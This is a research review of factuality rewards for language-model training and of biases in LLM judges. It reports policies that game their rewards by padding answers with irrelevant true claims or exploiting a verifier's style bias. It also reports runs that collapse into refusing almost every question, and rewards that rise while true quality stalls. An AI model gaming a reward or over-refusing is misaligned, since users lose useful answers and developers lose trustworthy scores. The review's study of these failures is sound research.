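If VeriScore supports $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail. The third adds μ if a judge considers the answer better than one written by the starting model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

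A reward based on precision alone favours cautious answers. An answer with 3 supported claims out of 3 scores 0.75, while one with 30 out of 40 scores 0.73, although most readers would learn far more from the second. With λ = 0.1, the detail term adds 0.14 to the short answer and 0.34 to the long one, raising their scores to 0.89 and 1.08.

The added 1 in the denominator also encourages detail. At perfect precision, one claim scores 0.50 and thirty score 0.97. If a further claim has probability $p$ of being supported, it raises the expected first term when

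$$\frac{F+p}{T+2}>\frac{F}{T+1}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{F}{T+1}$$

A claim is therefore worth adding if its chance of passing the fact check exceeds the answer's current score. For the answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, that threshold is 0.73, or 0.65 with a λ of 0.1.

Neither term depends on the question, so a model could score well on both by listing correct facts that don't answer it. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term is meant to prevent this.

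### What each part of the reward contributed

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on synthetic questions that resembled real users' requests but required factual knowledge. They first used SFT on 3,000 questions to teach the model to reason before answering, with the most precise of ten sampled answers as the target. They then trained it on another 4,000 questions, with four answers per question, using a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. To measure the win rate, GPT-4o compared answers with the starting model's.

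| Training | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | not given | 51.0 |
| SFT and DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | not given | 37.8 |
| RL: precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| RL: precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| RL: precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
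| RL: all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| RL: all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision and detail without relevance produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that this policy filled its answers with general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. Rewarding precision and relevance without detail gave a win rate of 54.4 percent and still raised precision by 23 points. The paper's main model uses this reward, with λ, the weight on detail, set to 0. Even with the relevance term, raising λ to 0.1 brought back some of the padding.

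Online training itself also appears to help, though by less than the main model's 17-point lead over DPO in win rate. The DPO pairs ranked answers by precision alone, so a fairer comparison is with the online run that rewarded only precision. That run beat DPO by two points in precision and six in win rate.

To guard against overfitting to the checker, the team used different language models for extraction and verification in training than in testing, and a weaker judge in training. But both versions of VeriScore follow the same procedure and rely on Google Search, so a weakness in the procedure could raise the scores in both.

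Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also tested two existing reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without such reasoning. QwQ-32B reached 38.3 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred QwQ's answers 68 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the reasoning models' reinforcement learning focused on mathematics and code at the expense of factual accuracy. Their own model also reasons before answering, so reasoning need not make a model less accurate. The four models compared here are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

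### Rewarding answers that nothing contradicts

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) instead of counting claims. The reward is 1 if the retrieved documents don't contradict anything in the answer and 0 otherwise.

They took their prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's models and stored up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages for each new answer, and Qwen3-32B reads the answer and the passages together. This method is two to four times faster than their VeriScore set-up because it does not extract claims or check them one by one.

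VeriScore counts a claim without evidence as an error, even if it is true. Binary RAR penalizes a claim only if a retrieved page contradicts it, so an invented school in a biography of a little-known actress can go unpenalized.

An all-or-nothing reward also discourages long answers. If each claim independently has a 90 percent chance of passing, an answer with 13 claims earns the reward 25 percent of the time, and one with 30 claims earns it 4 percent. Adding a claim can only lower that chance, so Binary RAR, unlike the VeriScore reward, never encourages it. How detailed the policy's answers are therefore depends on the KL penalty and the policy's existing tendencies.

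Long answers can also leave GRPO with nothing to learn from. At a 4 percent success rate, about 71 percent of groups of eight answers would contain no success, so every answer in those groups would get the same reward. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to verify facts, describes the same problem and avoids it by giving partial credit for sound reasoning.

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared several training signals on Qwen3-8B. The long-form hallucination rate averages two benchmarks. The short-form rate averages PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, and GPQA, which asks science questions. The last column averages ten tests of other abilities, including AlpacaEval.

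| Training | Long-form hallucination (%) | Short-form hallucination (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT on the most factual answers | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL: general judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL: VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL: Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

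Using the general judge's 0-to-10 rating of overall quality as the reward made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting an answer's factual error raised its score by only 0.1. VeriScore and Binary RAR performed similarly on long answers, but the policy trained with VeriScore lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR lowered the long-form hallucination rate from 66.2 to 37.7 percent, while VeriScore lowered it to 46.9 percent.

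On biographies, Binary RAR cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Most of the claims the policy dropped were therefore wrong or unsupported. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate also barely changed, from 59.4 to 59.3 percent.

The KL penalty was essential to this result. In an ablation with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.001, the policy earned high reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main runs used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B, which suggests that each model needs its own setting.

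They also planned to stop training if a checkpoint lost more than 10 percent on any general test. The results include those same tests, so some of the preserved ability may come from this choice of checkpoint. The VeriScore policy still lost 23 percent on AlpacaEval, so it is unclear whether they applied the rule equally to both policies.

### Are continuous rewards the problem?

One of the two papers presents VeriScore as a workable reward once a relevance term is added. The other concludes that models can easily exploit continuous scores such as VeriScore, and that a binary score is harder to exploit.

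| | Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Chen, Asai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Training prompts | Synthetic | From real conversations |
| VeriScore reward | Precision and relevance | Claim precision |
| Long-form hallucination (%) | 55.0 to 31.9 | 61.9 to 40.6 |
| Effect on answer quality | 54.4% win rate against the starting model | AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2% |

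Much of the disagreement probably comes from the relevance term. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe how their VeriScore baseline extracts and checks claims, but they don't mention a judge of relevance. In the other study, rewarding precision alone also made answers worse, with a win rate of 43.5 percent. The comparison is therefore a fair test of VeriScore as a reward by itself, but not of the full formula.

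A binary score is not enough to prevent exploitation. When Chen, Asai and colleagues turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5, answer quality still fell. It also fell when they rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted, because the policy wrote correct but less relevant statements. When the verifier used for Binary RAR gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead, the policy exploited its bias toward certain styles. Binary RAR seems to do better because it judges the whole answer, checks only for contradictions, and uses a strong enough KL penalty.

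*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding detail can improve answers. The experiments started from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Rewarding FActScore alone gave a win rate of 29.6 percent on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised it to 70.3 percent. In the Llama experiments, by contrast, rewarding detail without relevance had lowered the win rate. The starting model may explain the difference. The distilled model covered much less than the base model it came from, with a recall of 0.40 compared with 0.61, so it had more room to add useful detail.

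Their own method rewards detail that is relevant to the question. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the base model, check the claims against Wikipedia and save the supported ones as a checklist. They then reward the policy for covering the checklist without contradicting it, and a small model trained on the checked claims scores the truth of everything the policy writes. Scoring an answer takes about 2 seconds instead of 11 and requires no searches. On LongFact, the method raised the distilled model's recall from 0.40 to 0.67 and its precision from 0.76 to 0.78, with a win rate of 79 percent. However, the checklist contains only facts that the base model already produces, so the method cannot teach it new ones.

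### Later attempts to repeat the gains

Two teams that retrained models with these rewards in 2026 found much smaller gains. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used both rewards as baselines. On Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2 percent to 60.3 with the VeriScore reward and to 62.7 with Binary RAR. On Llama-3.1-8B, precision barely changed with either reward, but recall rose from 68 percent to about 81, because the policies had learned to write more claims at nearly the same error rate. These numbers may understate what the rewards can do, since a team has less reason to tune a rival method carefully when using it as a baseline.

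*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) is mainly an attempt to reproduce five methods, including the VeriScore reward with its relevance term but not Binary RAR. With the VeriScore reward, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on factual instructions, while the number of supported claims fell slightly. The original paper reported precision gains of about 20 points on both. But the reproduction ran for only 400 steps, 11 percent of the original training, and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. It shows that this limited training doesn't produce the original gains, but leaves open whether a full run would.

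Amatya and colleagues also counted filler claims, which are true but do not address the prompt. They found filler in 36 percent of the VeriScore policy's biographies, and biographies with more filler claims received higher rewards. This confirms that the reward still favors padding. It does not show that training caused the padding, because the methods that wrote long answers had filler in 36 to 46 percent of their biographies, and the VeriScore policy had the lowest share.

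Very short answers can distort precision too. FAITH, a method trained on short questions, had the highest precision on biographies, but its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims. In the reproduction, FLAME improved biography precision by only about half as much as Lin and colleagues reported. Its win rate was 37.7 percent instead of the reported 51.2 percent, so the reproduction did not confirm that FLAME preserved helpfulness.

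### When "I don't know" pays

For short questions, the reward also has to put a price on abstention. If the policy would be right with probability $p$, answering pays more than abstaining when

$$p>\frac{r_{\text{abstain}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}}-r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

An ordinary right-or-wrong reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a false answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a three-level reward to score the two differently. KnowRL, which also checks facts in the model's reasoning, gives abstention a positive score.

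| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three levels | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under Binary RAR, answering can never earn more than abstaining, so a policy trained only to maximize reward could refuse every question. The KL penalty kept Qwen3-8B from doing so. It abstained on 55 percent of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22 to 40 percent. Per 100 questions, its right answers fell from about 20 to 18 and its wrong answers from about 71 to 27. On GPQA it abstained on 27.5 percent, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 49 to 61 percent. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the model to guess instead of abstaining, its accuracy on both tests was slightly higher than before training, so training had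 not reduced its ability to answer.

Other set-ups have been less stable. In Amatya and colleagues' experiments, four runs of KnowRL ended with the model refusing 97 to 100 percent of questions. In a run with a lower learning rate and a preparatory SFT stage, refusals stayed near 0.2 percent. They also used 500 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions, to test the checkpoint that KnowRL's developers had released. Refusals had risen from 10 to 93 percent, and the number of right answers had fallen from nine to two. Reported accuracy still rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, because it counts only the questions the model answered.

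*KARL* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to groups of samples that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If seven of eight samples are wrong and earn −1, and one abstains and earns 0, GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of +2.65. The advantage would be the same if abstaining earned −0.9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Early in training, when the model is often wrong, such groups are common and push it towards abstaining on everything. Once all the samples abstain, their rewards are equal and learning stops.

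The size of the abstention reward does matter in groups that also contain right answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the abstention reward for each question according to how much the policy's samples agree. This beat a fixed three-level reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

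Reinforcement learning can also make a model answer correctly more often. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a reward for correct answers raised a Llama model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 30 to 46 percent when a language model judged whether answers matched the reference. Requiring an exact match raised it only to 32 percent, because the model rarely earned the reward. Rewards were also rare on SimpleQA, where the method struggled because the model almost never answered correctly before training. On such questions, a developer has more to gain from training the model to abstain.

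### Confidence in each claim

A model writing a biography may be sure of a birthplace but unsure of a date, so it needs to decide which claims to include, not just whether to answer. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to list its claims and give each a confidence from 0 to 1. The final answer leaves out claims below a chosen threshold. Their factuality reward adds $1-\varepsilon$ for each correct claim and subtracts ε for each incorrect one. With their ε of 0.6, including a claim raises the expected reward if the claim has more than a 60 percent chance of being correct, whatever else the answer contains.

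They first tried to reward accuracy and honest confidence together by adding $1-(z-c)^2$ for each claim, where $z$ is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the stated confidence. This should encourage honesty, because for a claim with a 70 percent chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and stating 1 earns 0.70. Yet about 95 percent of the policy's stated confidences ended up above 0.9. The gain from honesty shrinks as more claims become correct. For a claim with a 95 percent chance of being right, stating 0.95 earns only 0.0025 more on average than stating 1. GRPO also compares whole answers with different claims, so differences in accuracy outweigh differences in calibration.

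Liu and Wang therefore trained the confidences separately, using DPO on pairs with the same claims but different confidences. They excluded the tokens that express confidence from the updates in the later factuality training. On FactBench, a set of difficult user prompts, the finished model gave a correct claim higher confidence than an incorrect one 67 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the starting model and 50 percent for guessing. A user who relied on these confidences would still often be misled.

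Liu and Wang's comparison of their method with the VeriScore reward does not show that either is better. They report 65.9 percent precision on biographies, compared with 47.1 percent for the VeriScore reward, but they took the second figure from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Liu and Wang measured the starting model's precision at 45.7 percent, while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured the same model at 25.9 percent. Over these baselines, Liu and Wang's method gained 20 points and the VeriScore reward gained 21.

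Luo and colleagues get a similar effect without reinforcement learning. They use VeriScore to mark each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, have GPT-5 remove the unreliable content from the answer, and train the model on the result. Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2 to 70.8 percent, while recall fell from 79.4 to 73.1. Some of the precision gain may come from using VeriScore for both the training labels and the test.

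*FARCA* (2026) also fact-checks the model's reasoning. It scores the claims against evidence, gives more weight to those it can check reliably, and adds the result to a reward for the final answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) rewards a model for accurately expressing how uncertain it is about each sentence, and separately for answering correctly. A model that firmly held a false belief would still earn the first reward by stating it confidently.

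### Human checks and poorly documented topics

Nearly all of these results rely on automated scores. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no human validation, which they considered too expensive. The best check is an audit by Amatya and colleagues, in which two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where both agreed, VeriScore was right on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. Its precision scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Used as a reward, however, it would often penalize true statements, particularly those for which search finds no evidence.

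The audit covered models that had changed little in training. A policy trained against VeriScore for thousands of steps might produce more false claims that VeriScore accepts, but nobody has repeated the audit on such a policy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when the training checker agreed with a reference panel on only 76 to 82 percent of judgements, its reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. With a checker that agreed on 92 percent, the reward and the panel's scores rose together.

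The choice of evidence also makes a large difference. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed. Web pages support more claims, but they can also repeat errors, and a policy can earn reward by repeating the same errors.

Precision and claim counts also would not show that a biography of Curie left out both of her Nobel Prizes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes measuring how many of the important facts in retrieved documents an answer covers. This would reveal such omissions, but it still depends on having good documents.

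For obscure topics, the documents needed to check an answer may not exist. Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped every training prompt for which they retrieved fewer than three documents, because so little evidence was rarely enough to tell whether an answer was true. This kept unreliable rewards out of training, but the policy was never trained on the questions whose answers a user would find hardest to check.

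## Judge errors that training amplifies

How much a judge's mistakes harm a policy depends less on their number than on whether they favour the same kind of answer. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 preference labels are wrong, and each wrong label is as likely to favour a confident answer as a plain one. Mistakes in one direction will typically outnumber those in the other by about 50, so nearly all of them cancel. A judge that mislabels only 500 pairs, but always in favour of the confident answer, creates an imbalance of 500, which pushes the policy towards confidence ten times as strongly.

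### A small bias under a weak penalty

The exact solution of the training objective shows how far such a push can carry a policy. Suppose 30 percent of the policy's answers to a question are confident and wrong, and 70 percent are plain and right. The judge can't tell which are true and would score them all equally, except that it overrates confidence by 0.5. Training then moves the share of wrong answers from $p$ to $p'$, where

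$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{0.5/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β = 0.1, the odds of a wrong answer grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and the share of wrong answers rises from 30 to about 98 percent. With β = 0.5, the share rises to 54 percent.

A random error of the same size has no such effect. If the judge adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability each time it scores an answer, both kinds of answer still have the same expected reward, and the best policy is still the one the developer started with. The noise has no pattern for the policy to learn, though training needs more samples to average it out.

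A biased judge can still improve the policy if it recognizes truth often enough to reward it, on average, more than it rewards whatever tends to accompany errors. If a judge that adds 0.5 to wrong answers also added an average of 0.3 to right ones, the wrong answers would keep a net advantage of 0.2 and rise to 76 percent at β = 0.1. They would decline only if the average bonus for truth exceeded 0.5.

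### How random noise becomes a fixed error

AlpacaFarm's noise experiment seems to contradict this, because the win rate began to fall only when a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. But the policy trained on the scores of a reward model, which repeats any mistake it learned by chance from its limited labels every time it scores the same answer.

A stock phrase might appear in one of the two answers in each of five pairs, and a consistent annotator would reject it every time. If each label has a 25 percent chance of being reversed, the chance that at least three of the five favour the phrase is about 10 percent. In a dataset with a thousand such phrases, about a hundred would have mostly favourable labels. Three favourable labels out of five correspond to a reward gap of ln(3/2), or 0.41. With β = 0.1, that gap would raise the phrase's frequency from 1 percent of the policy's answers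 to 37 percent. If each phrase occurred in 50 pairs instead of five, the chance of a misleading majority would be less than one in 10,000.

The numbers are only an illustration, because real reward models don't estimate each phrase separately. But they show why noise that is harmless in a very large dataset can be harmful in a small one.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

The classic measurements of overoptimization come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the cost of human labels, the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and it labelled 100,000 pairs without noise. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, then optimized answers for the proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

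The gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $a$ and $b$ be constants fitted separately to each method and reward model. The curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their scores stayed useful for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early, since it kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. The team warned that this result might depend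 on their settings.

Noise alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score $\hat X$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, all normally distributed with mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;\hat X$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better on average. This kind of error shrinks the improvement but never turns it into a loss, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Such errors grow as the policy moves away from the data, and they can reverse the gains from training.

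Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, with DPO and related methods. The reinforcement learning formula fitted their win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall itself.

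Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. Leaving aside a factor for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, the gain in true reward can be at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $M$ is the number of comparisons. Beyond $K=\log M$, letting the policy move further gives it no more useful information to act on. A developer with ten times as much data should therefore relax the KL limit only slightly.

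They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of log M, which grows by only 40 percent as M rises from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the firmest conclusion is that returns on more data diminish very quickly. When random noise changed a third of the labels, the scores followed the trend less closely. Aouad and colleagues suspect that the rule holds for noisy labels only in larger datasets.

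In all the gold-model experiments, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the judge that provides the labels overrates confidence, collecting more labels will only teach the reward model that bias more exactly.

### Length and position

A preference for longer answers is the best-documented bias and the one that grows most visibly in training. In AlpacaFarm, simulated annotators chose the longer answer 64 percent of the time, and answers more than doubled in length under PPO. Answers also more than doubled in length over two rounds of self-rewarding training. Some of this is not error, because people often want more detail. But length is also easy to learn. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that smaller models, and models held to a tighter KL budget, relied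 more on simple features such as length. A strong KL penalty may therefore limit how much a policy learns but still let it learn to write longer answers.

Judges also show position bias, but it affects the policy differently. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed 20 models pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, each pair in both orders. When neither answer was the judge's own, a judge that ignored order should have picked any given answer both times in about half the pairs. LongCat-Flash-Chat did so in 43 percent, DeepSeek-R1 in 11 percent and Llama-3.2-3B in less than 1 percent. For the last two, order seems to have decided most of these comparisons.

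If the developer shuffles the answers, however, each one gets the better position equally often. The judge's systematic position bias then becomes random noise in the training labels, and harms the policy only as other label noise does. The bias becomes dangerous when the order carries information. For example, if one model's answers always come first, the reward model can learn to reward that model's style.

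### Confidence and flattery

Shuffling doesn't correct for confident wording or flattery, because they are part of the answer itself. Both have increased during training. Assurances of correctness became more common in Rentschler and Roberts' long run, as did soothing stock phrases in Constitutional AI's overtrained assistant. Neither experiment measured how many points the judge awarded for such phrases.

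A developer can measure this bonus by having the judge score the same answer with and without the phrase, then put the difference into the formula for the odds. With β = 0.1, a bonus of only 0.1 makes the odds of the phrase 2.7 times as high.

Flattery can also mean agreeing with a user's mistake. Suppose a user writes, "I think Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1903. Is that right?" A judge that rewards agreement will mark down an answer that corrects the date to 1911. The developer can detect this by removing the user's opinion from the prompt and checking whether the correct answer's score goes up. This test needs a question with a known answer but no human preference labels.

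### Self-preference, or better answers?

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that judges still favour their own outputs, and those of models from the same family, after researchers account for quality. The paper lists two possible explanations for self-preference besides favouritism. Models may favour familiar text, or they may rate a certain style as good and write in it for that reason.

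Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. They used mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and code, where a program can check which answer is correct. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The models that did best on the tasks chose their own answers most often, and they were usually right to do so. When exactly one of two mathematical answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 97 percent of the time.

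But when its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred it to the correct alternative 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent on the knowledge questions. This is compatible with the previous finding because a strong model is seldom the one in error. If its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, it can choose its own answer every time and still be right 96 percent of the time.

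The 86 percent is not proof of favouritism either, because a model that has made a mistake in a calculation may accept the same result from anyone. To distinguish favouritism from a shared error, researchers would have to show the judge another model's solution containing the same mistake. The distinction matters little for training, because either way the policy is rewarded for repeating its mistake.

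*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference on open-ended questions, where no program can determine which answer is better. It takes the win rate a judge gives its own answers and subtracts the win rate they get from the combined verdict of three outside models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3 percent against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the outside models gave them 54.5 percent, so by this measure it did not favour itself. Self-preference was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Differences of two or three points mean little, because the outside models agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time on a sample of 100 pairs.

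Style accounts for part of the preference. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same lively style, the gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Yang, Hu and colleagues found no comparable advantage for strong models. They used only pairs whose scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. The table shows, in percent, how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders, how often it picked a given answer by another model in both orders, and the difference.

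| Judge | Own answer | Another model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | +22.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.8 | 41.8 | +18.1 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3 | 33.7 | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 11.9 | 27.1 | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. A judge that favoured other models' answers may not be biased against its own. The two scoring models differed from each other by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin that defined equal quality. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude would have been right to prefer the alternatives. Some of the paper's results by task are also hard to reconcile with its totals. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has an overall difference of 12 points, but a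 difference of at least 34 points on each of three task types that make up 86 percent of the prompts.

The studies seem to disagree about whether stronger models are fairer judges because they measure different things. Chen, Wang and colleagues average over all of a model's answers, so a strong bias that appears only on its rare mistakes hardly affects the result. Chen, Wei and colleagues examine those mistakes separately. The mistakes should concern a developer who trains on the verdicts more, because those are the cases where the label is wrong.

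Another way to separate self-preference from quality would be to have a model compare its own work with better work by a person. This is still possible with current models, which fall short of people on some tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and produced a cluttered chart, while a designer produced a clean and simple one. If Fable 5.1 judged that pair and preferred its own chart, higher quality could not explain the choice, although a different taste in charts might.

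The effect of self-preference on training depends on which answers the judge compares. In self-rewarding training, the policy writes both answers in a pair, so a bonus for its own writing raises both scores equally and cancels out. The judge can still favor the answer with phrasing more typical of the policy, and training would strengthen that preference. The full bonus applies when the judge compares the policy's answer with one from a person or another model. The self-preference studies above measured judges but did not train policies on their verdicts, so they don't show that the bias grows from round to round.

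### Shared errors and preference leakage

A separate judge can make the same mistakes as the policy if both learned from similar text. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, even models from OpenAI and Google shared failures at more than twice the chance rate. If two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions, both would be wrong on 1 percent if their errors were independent, and on 2 percent at twice the chance rate. The second model would still expose most of the first one's errors, but training is most likely to reinforce the errors it misses, because both models accept them. Majority voting is the extreme case, since the policy supplies both the answer and the verdict. Search-based checkers can also share the policy's errors when a false claim is common on the web.

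A judge can also favour a policy because the policy learned from that judge or from a closely related model, which is called preference leakage. Suppose GPT-4 writes the training answers for one model and Claude writes them for another. If GPT-4 then judges the two models, it may rate the first higher because that model has picked up GPT-4's style. The comparison looks independent because GPT-4 wrote neither of the answers it is judging.

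The risk is greatest when the same model labels the training data and scores the result, as GPT-4o-mini did for F-DPO. Similarly, masking in Mask-DPO raised scores much more on the checker that had labelled its training data than on FActScore, although part of that difference may be because the two checkers measure different things.

Similar training data may hide self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. The models may have become fairer judges, or their answers may have become so alike that each judge now favoured both. A test that compares a model only with similar models can't distinguish between these explanations.

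### Matching the remedy to the error

Querying the judge a second time with the answers in reverse order deals with position bias. Lee and colleagues averaged the two results, while Chen, Wei and colleagues recorded a tie when the judge chose a different answer each time. For training, dropping such ties removes labels that reflect order more than quality. Swapping doesn't correct for length, flattery or self-preference, because those biases don't depend on the answer's position.

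Length control works better for measurement than for training. The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval brought the leaderboard somewhat closer to users' votes. But when Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective, overoptimization persisted and may have worsened, possibly because training then amplified some other feature that was overrated in the labels.

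Asking the judge about one quality at a time may reduce the influence of style. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent in judges with a marked bias. Their description suggests that the procedure also replaced separate scores with direct comparisons, so the gain may not come from the five questions alone. In experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, letting judges reason at length before their verdict also made them less likely to favor their own wrong answers.

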